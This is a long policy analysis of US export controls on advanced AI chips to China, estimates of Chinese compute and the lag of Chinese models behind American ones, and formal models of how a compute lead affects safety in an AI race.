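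| Remote access | Less foreign compute for Chinese companies to rent |

The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022. Nvidia and AMD had already received notices in late August that limited some of their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The October rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and goods for making advanced chips or supercomputers in China. It restricted a chip only if the chip was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower chip-to-chip links.

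A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new test was performance density, which is processing performance divided by die area. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third parties, and it restricted more manufacturing tools. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory.

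In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) then extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools. China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting exports of graphite (Holland & Knight, 2024). In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip was meant for a data centre unless they could show otherwise. TSMC's work for a shell company that supplied Huawei had shown the need for such a rule.

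The Trump administration then loosened some controls and tightened others. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a late Biden administration rule that set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. At the same time it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic and has more and faster memory, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

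BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. BIS previously presumed it would refuse such licences, but it now considers each application on its merits if the chip falls below certain performance limits. The H200 falls below them, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed them. The rule also requires that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, that the order not take foundry capacity away from those customers, and that the buyer keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

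That same month, Congress was considering tighter limits on cloud access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that these moves sent "mixed signals" about US goals.

### How China still gets foreign compute

Licensed sales could be the largest source. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, estimates in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that the cap allows about 900,000 H200-equivalents and will at first rise by 150,000 a quarter. IAPS compares this with about two years of Chinese production, based on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that China makes 227,400 to 606,400 chips of the H100 and H200 generation a year. The full range implies one and a half to four years of production. On Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, it is about one year. The cap is large by any of these estimates, but the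 chips will reach China only if Nvidia gets licences and Beijing lets them in.

Smuggling appears smaller in the trade records and is much harder to measure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on eight-chip servers at an assumed $300,000 each, it would have bought about 85,000 chips. Part of the difference may not be smuggling, because customs offices classify goods differently. Smuggled chips also reach China by other routes, which these figures don't cover.

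Buyers can build up stockpiles, such as Huawei's store of foreign memory, before any control they see coming, but they can use each stockpile only once.

For years, renting was the easiest way for Chinese companies to use restricted chips. A Chinese company could not buy an H100, even for a subsidiary in Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates that restriction to November 2023 and reports that BIS confirmed it in May 2026 guidance. But the company could apparently rent time on the same chip from a Malaysian or American firm. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly what Meta had worldwide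 at the start of 2024. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

Nobody knows how much compute China rents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60 per cent. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* also gives a figure of at least 60 per cent for 2026. With a 60 per cent increase, rented chips would supply 37.5 per cent of the total (0.6 ÷ 1.6). However, King's figure is based on an assumed share of the cloud market, not a count of contracts, so it mainly indicates how much compute renting could add.

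Estimates of China's total compute are not much firmer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals to get about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion article works backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models and gets 2.8 million, but its author admits to a good deal of guessing, and the close match may be luck. If 2.7 million is roughly right, Huawei's entire production for 2026 equals about a third of the compute China already uses.

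### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026, BIS issued a rule against renting GPUs remotely. Its announcement says the rule ensures that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in third countries, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

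An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the calculation is

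1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). At 40 per cent of full speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, a thirteenth of what 10,000 would. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips were B200s, they would be nearly seven times the threshold.

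The exporter must get the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products, is exempt once the parties file certain information.

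Exporting the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a high risk of diversion, now requires a licence. Customers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports each month. BIS will weigh the quality of each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). The rule also makes it harder for foreign foundries to treat an advanced chip from a Chinese designer as uncontrolled.

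Pressure for such a rule had been building. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says the rule came days after a scandal over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that American officials had reportedly wanted to put on a restricted list. It also reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

The rule's effect depends on which licences BIS grants. It will review applications case by case, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to approving them. BIS has not explained what would count for or against an applicant. Because the threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, a Chinese company might also split its rentals among unconnected operators. This would be workable for serving users, though poor for training a large model.

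The rule has a larger gap in the United States itself, because it does not cover chips that have not left the country. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese companies towards American ones. The rule could therefore redirect some Chinese spending to American cloud companies, where Washington can monitor it more easily. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access to chips in both foreign and American data centres.

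BIS may also have to defend its authority. It now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals, but it used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, which understates their weakness.

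### The argument that controls backfire

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial case against controls in May 2025, calling them a failure and saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. On this view, Chinese AI companies would buy Nvidia's chips if they could and keep writing their software for CUDA, which would leave Huawei with few demanding customers to learn from. Controls force those companies to buy Chinese chips, put up with the faults and help fix them.

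Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but later evidence fits a good part of what Huang said. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier, and it went from a loss to a profit of about 1 billion yuan. By late 2026 Huawei was claiming to outsell Nvidia in China. DeepSeek's work on software for the Ascend 950 is probably the best example, because other companies can reuse it even if Nvidia's chips return. CXMT's huge profits are weaker evidence, since they come almost entirely from ordinary memory rather than AI chips.

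Defenders of controls answer that Beijing wanted its own chips long before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, called for China to produce 70 per cent of its core components and materials domestically by 2025. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910, made by TSMC, in 2019. American pressure affected some of this history, since Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC the next year, but the fund and the plan came earlier. They show that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency, but not that Chinese companies would have bought inferior chips to help achieve it. In semiconductors, China fell far short of the plan's targets.

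Beijing has since shown that it will protect the market itself. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for China. In January 2026, as Washington was moving to allow exports of Nvidia's H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that the chip could not enter the country. Because Beijing is willing to block legal imports, it does not need American controls to create demand for Huawei's chips. Years of sudden American bans may have helped persuade Beijing to do this, but loosening the controls now would not necessarily win back the customers Nvidia lost.

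David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in June 2026, argues that export controls work because Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, a gap that could reach 17 times in 2027. If Huawei keeps to its September plans, the 2027 figure would be roughly half that. More importantly, Nvidia was far ahead before the controls began, so we cannot infer from a large gap how much of it the controls caused.

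### Chips and tools pull in different directions

Much of the dispute becomes easier to settle if chip controls and tool controls are kept apart. To a first approximation,

domestic output = the smaller of (demand for Chinese chips, capacity to make them)

A ban on foreign chips raises demand for Chinese ones, but that demand increases production only if factories have spare capacity. Bans on chipmaking tools, memory or foundry services reduce the capacity to make Chinese chips.

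Chinese chipmakers currently have little spare capacity in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as the long waits for Huawei's 950DT show. More orders raise Huawei's income and fund more research, but they cannot increase its output much until it gets more memory. SMIC could already supply dies for several times as many chips as Huawei finishes, so Huawei could make far more if South Korean companies were free to sell it HBM. This is fairly direct evidence that the memory controls are reducing Chinese production, even if the chip controls are encouraging it.

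The same reasoning makes H200 sales a doubtful way to slow China. Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so in the first years the imports would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace Chinese chips. The 900,000 H200s allowed under the cap could do nearly as much arithmetic as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028. Even if the sales stopped Huawei from making any of those Ascends, China would have about as much compute as it would without the sales, and would have it sooner. Sales could still slow China after 2030 by keeping Chinese developers on CUDA and reducing Huawei's income, but Beijing has strong reasons to prevent that.

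Controls on chipmaking tools can also backfire. Chinese factories that cannot buy foreign machines buy from Chinese toolmakers instead, and China's EUV programme exists largely because ASML is barred from selling China an EUV machine. Kyle Chan, in testimony prepared for a House committee hearing in April 2026, describes an aggressive campaign for self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry. But an EUV machine is much harder to replace than an AI chip. Huawei had a serviceable AI chip in 2019, while Epoch AI does not expect China's EUV work to produce useful results before 2030. Selling the machines now would give SMIC the denser process years sooner, so the argument for selling chips to keep China dependent does not apply to tools.

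The case for chip controls will probably weaken as China's factories improve. If CXMT expands its HBM output as planned, Chinese companies may eventually be able to make more chips than they can sell in competition with Nvidia. Demand would then replace memory as the limit on Huawei's growth, and keeping Nvidia out of China would start to help Huawei expand. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviews bills before Congress on chipmaking tools, cloud access and chip tracking. Of these measures, tighter tool controls would do the most to delay that shift, but only if the Netherlands and Japan, which make many of the machines, cooperate.

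## How much does a shortage of chips slow a country's AI?

Chinese chipmakers produce only a few per cent as much compute as Nvidia, and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy or rent instead. Yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. Either compute matters less than supporters of export controls assume, or Chinese developers have found ways around the shortage, some of which may not last.

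### What developers do with their chips

A developer uses compute for final training runs, research experiments, serving users and, increasingly, running AI systems that do research. A chip shortage affects each use differently.

A final training run produces the model that the developer releases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it general knowledge and skill. During post-training, the developer refines how the model performs particular tasks, such as writing code. A developer with too few linked chips has to shrink or delay the pretraining run.

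Developers run experiments to choose the methods for the final training run. With fewer chips, researchers test fewer ideas and their methods improve more slowly. The shortage also makes hiring harder. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* lists the lack of freedom to experiment, along with pay of roughly one-eighth the American level, among the reasons Chinese laboratories struggle to attract researchers from the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

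Poor or scattered chips are easier to use for serving users than for training models, because separate data centres can answer separate requests. A shortage means slower answers, usage limits and lost revenue. American companies may face the same problems, since demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A developer that publishes its model's weights can avoid some of this harm, because customers can run the model on their own chips.

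AI systems that do research write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Running them uses chips in much the same way as serving users does, but the product is better AI.

Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. If that is right, a company with a tenth of a leading developer's compute could match the leader's pretraining with 70 per cent of its own compute, but would need five and a half times all the compute it has to match the leader's post-training.

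### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a Chinese model's score and finding when an American model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this in June 2026 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), scored 51, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best American model scored 60. A Chinese company would reach 60 in another 3.4 months only if Chinese models improved as fast as American ones had.

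New models arrive in jumps, so the estimated lag between Chinese and American models depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, describes three methods. Comparing a Chinese model with the next more capable American model makes the lag look too short, and comparing it with the next less capable one makes the lag look too long. Fitting smooth trends to both groups avoids this bias but can hide a sudden change.

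The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests AI models, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking and mathematics, and judged it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

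p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

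On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked only two months behind. It nearly matched GPT-5.5 on a mathematics contest, at 97 per cent against 100. But it scored 44 per cent against 78 on a private test of translating software between programming languages, and 46 against 79 on a set of non-public puzzles. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, so its estimate is more trustworthy.

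The pattern seems to be general. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open models and closed ones, whose weights stay private, by almost a factor of two. According to the analysis, private tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by using outside companies to run Chinese models, and those companies may run the models badly and make them look worse than they are.

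Most other measurements also compare open models with closed ones, which is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States because the best open models are mostly Chinese. However, this leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 4. Epoch AI found that the best open models since January 2026 had been an average of four months behind closed ones on its Epoch Capabilities Index, another combination of benchmarks. In October 2025, it had measured a three-month gap.

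*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking. It compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has few of them. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025.

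Barry's Epoch AI study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. AISI had warned that its own result could not show whether open models would repeat the sudden improvement in hacking that two American models made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on an unrelated test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

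| Evaluation | Model tested | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Some analysts think China is much closer. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites a Stanford report, among others, suggesting that China is erasing the American lead this year. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 3 per cent behind the leading American model on the LiveBench benchmark, with 81.1 points against 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year.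 But a gap in points is a poor measure of how many months one model is behind another, especially when both are near the top of the scale.

There is better evidence that Chinese models have become useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 in 2025.

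Most of the evidence up to the summer of 2026 is consistent with Chinese models trailing American ones by four to eight months, and private tests suggest a lag in the upper half of that range. The gap has probably grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in November the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one 47. A change in the index's method accounts for part of the difference. The article also estimates a lag of up to nine months but names no source for it.

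### A rule of thumb

We can estimate the lag caused by a given shortage of compute with a simple formula. Effective compute equals physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a better method needs a third as many operations for the same result, effective compute triples.

Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and the follower's grows by a factor of g each year. After T years the follower's has grown by a factor of g^T. It reaches the leader's present level when g^T = R, so

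lead in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A tenfold gap in compute then gives a lead of ln(10) / ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about ten months.

Nvidia will make about 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. At the same growth rate, a gap of that size gives a lead of 14 months. Compute is growing so fast that even a very large shortage delays a country by only about a year, which makes the short measured lags less puzzling. Conversely, a lag of four to eight months implies that the leader has 2.5 to 6 times as much effective compute.

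The lead depends heavily on g, as this table of leads in months shows.

| Follower's yearly growth (g) | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 25 | 36 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 | 22 |
| 15 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 30 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

A g of 15 is probably too high if China has to rely on its own factories. In Epoch AI's generous scenario for 2030, Huawei's output roughly doubles each year. If methods still improve threefold each year, g would be 6, and a tenfold gap would mean a lead of 15 months instead of 10.

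The gap would also grow. If American effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year while China's grew sixfold, a tenfold gap would become 25-fold after a year, and the lead would be almost 22 months. The lead would stay constant only if both sides grew at the same rate.

The formula also assumes that both sides use the same share of their compute for their best models and that data and talent make no difference. If the leader has secret methods that are twice as efficient, R doubles, which adds about three months to the lead when g is 15.

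The formula fails altogether in some situations. A follower may own plenty of chips but be unable to link enough of them for one large training run, and an average growth rate doesn't reflect that barrier. A follower may also train on the outputs of the leader's models, in which case its own models can improve faster than its compute grows.

### Why the lag is shorter than chip output suggests

The most obvious explanation is that Chinese developers use many foreign chips. ChinaTalk estimates that all the compute available to China is equivalent to 2.7 million H100s, and Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 8.5 times that. Using 8.5 as R gives a lead of nine to ten months, which is much closer to the measured lags. The ratio is crude, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide and American companies also own older ones.

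Moonshot rents its training compute, mostly abroad, and normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all foreign access, and a person familiar with the company says capacity in China could not replace what it lost, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. If each release still brings the same improvement, doubling the interval halves ln(g) and so doubles the lead. These forecasts come from unnamed people, though, and Washington may still license some of the rentals.

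The damage would vary by developer. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers, which train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

Followers also learn from research that others have paid for. They can read published papers, and even when a method is unpublished, knowing that it works can save them many failed experiments. OpenAI demonstrated the first widely used reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, in September 2024 without publishing its full method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

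Distillation saves still more. The follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. The Korea Times reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation that month. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

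The effect of American companies' improved defences against distillation suggests that it had helped Chinese developers a good deal. According to The Business Times, people familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai say the new safeguards have slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, while limits on rented compute affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Leading developers use a large share of their compute for post-training, so a follower that lacks the compute for as much trial and error gains a lot from ready-made answers.

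Through distillation, a developer can copy only the skills that appear in a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may partly explain why K3 is weak at hacking, a subject on which American companies restrict their models. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American tests that the article describes.

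Catching up also takes less compute over time. If methods become three times as efficient each year, matching a given model takes half as much compute after eight months. According to AISI, tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. But the costs were much closer when CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's was up to 53 per cent cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41 per cent more expensive on the other two. So much of the apparent Chinese saving is available to anyone who builds a model of that ability later. Chinese prices are also an imperfect guide to developers' costs, because the country's developers are in a price war.

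Foreign chips and distillation probably explain most of the difference between the measured lags and the 14-month lag implied by chip output. The US government is trying to cut off both the chips and the distillation. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term and thinks the real test will be models trained entirely on Chinese chips.

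### What pooling would change

National compute totals can mislead, because individual laboratories rather than countries train models. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20. If five American laboratories share the American total equally, each has 20. A single Chinese project with all of China's compute would have as much as each American laboratory, despite the fivefold national gap.

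The table applies the formula to each country's largest project, with g set to 15. A country that does not pool its compute divides it equally among five laboratories.

| Who pools | Largest American project | Largest Chinese project | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 4 | 7 months |
| China only | 20 | 20 | None |
| United States only | 100 | 4 | 14 months |
| Both | 100 | 20 | 7 months |

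China thus has more to gain from pooling its compute while American compute remains divided. If the United States pooled its compute too, the original lead would return, and each side's largest project would be five times as big as before.

The illustration overstates the benefit of pooling. China's chips are spread among many data centres and include both Nvidia and Huawei models, which run different software. Many also have to keep serving users. A government could give one project the legal right to use all these chips, but they would not work together like a single cluster.

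*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumes that China pools its AI resources. China starts with about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its best company is about six months behind. In mid-2026 Beijing merges the country's leading AI work into a collective around that company. The collective soon has almost half of China's AI compute and gets most of the country's new chips.

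The predicted six-month lag has held up well. The predicted 12 per cent share now looks somewhat high, because China's estimated 2.7 million H100-equivalents are just under 12 per cent of what Nvidia alone will make in 2026. The merger has not visibly happened. In December 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba were still competitors, and Moonshot was looking for chips to rent in Europe rather than drawing on a state reserve.

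### When AI does the research

A shortage of chips may matter more once AI systems do most AI research. At present, a few talented people can partly make up for having fewer chips. According to Qian, DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. But if AI systems do the research, the number of researchers depends on how many copies a developer can run, and therefore on its chips.

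A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose that

research speed = E^a × L^(1 − a)

where E is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and a, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how much experiments matter. Take a = 0.5, which is an assumption rather than a measurement. If two countries have equally good human researchers but one has ten times as much compute for experiments, it does research about 3.2 times as fast. If AI systems do the research and their number also grows in proportion to compute, it does research ten times as fast.

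The lead would then grow even if both countries added chips at the same rate. Suppose each side's physical compute grows fivefold in a year, but automation lets the leader improve its methods ninefold while the follower's still improve threefold. A tenfold gap in effective compute would become 30-fold by the end of the year, and the lead would increase from about 10 months to 15.

Sceptics reply that experiments are the bottleneck. A million automated researchers with few spare chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. In the extreme case where a equals 1, extra researchers add nothing, so automation does not speed up research at all. This is a serious objection to forecasts of explosive progress, but it does not help a country short of chips, because in that case a rival with ten times the compute for experiments would already be doing research ten times as fast.

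Diminishing returns are a better reason to expect the lead to stay modest, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If the efficiency of methods grows only with the square root of all the research done, ten times as much research makes them 3.2 times as efficient. With g at 15, this adds about five months to the lead, or less if the follower can copy the new methods without running the experiments itself.

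The type of chip matters too. AI systems that do research spend much of their time generating text and code, which suits Huawei's chips better than training does. But a chip running one of these systems can't also serve paying customers or run experiments, and a country with few chips would have to choose between these uses sooner.

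## Does a lead in chips make the race safer?

The best American models are roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and a bigger advantage in chips could lengthen that lead. Many supporters of export controls say a longer lead would make AI safer. A developer with no rival close behind can delay a release, test a model longer, or fix a fault before training the next one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, argues that a close race would press companies in both countries to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

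On this view a lead is a stock of time. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction v of its former speed, while the follower carries on as before. The follower draws level after L / (1 − v) months, and by then the leader has delayed its own progress by

(1 − v) × L / (1 − v) = L months

A six-month lead therefore allows six months of delay, whether the leader stops completely for six months or runs at half speed for a year. The delay can be longer if the follower learns by copying the leader's models, because slowing the leader then slows the follower too.

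Sceptics reply that leaders use the extra time to go faster. Companies earn more with better models, and governments want the military and economic benefits early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Formal models of racing help show when a leader would choose caution.

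### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s, the safety level that team chose. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes losing. If it fails, it causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

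Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − D, so overtaking is worth just under s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower gains by overtaking only if

s − D > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > D / e. The leader can therefore afford safety of up to s = D / e before the follower has a reason to cut corners and overtake. If D / e is more than 1, the leader can afford complete safety.

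With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The follower is then indifferent between overtaking and staying behind. To overtake, it would have to cut its safety to 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2 to it, the same as losing (0.5 × 0.4). If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

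| Chance of disaster | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| D = 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| D = 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

These percentages illustrate how a rival's new chip factories could make the leader less careful, since more Chinese compute means a smaller D. They are not forecasts, because nobody can measure capability or safety on these scales. Suppose D is proportional to the lead in months, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides' compute. If the United States has ten times China's compute and its own total stays the same, China would have to roughly triple its compute to halve D. Doubling it would lower D from 0.2 to 0.14 and raise the chance of disaster from 60 to 72 per cent.

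Enmity matters as much as the lead. If a policy raises the lead D from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises enmity e from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Export controls could plausibly raise both, because they slow the rival and convince it that losing would harm it.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public and each team draws its capability at random between 0 and μ, the average chance of disaster with n teams is

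1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

as long as μ is less than e. With μ = 0.5 and e = 1, this gives 83 per cent for two teams and 92 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

Mergers also affect D, which is the distance between the two best teams, wherever they are. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. A national lead over China gives neither company much room to slow down if the other is a few weeks behind. If they merged, or if a binding rule slowed both, the nearest rival would be Chinese and the national lead would become usable. This is a safety argument for a national project even if the state is no better than companies at building AI, but it assumes that whoever ran the project would want to use the lead for safety.

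### What rivals know about each other

In the model, knowing teams' capabilities can also be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these results for two teams.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
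| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
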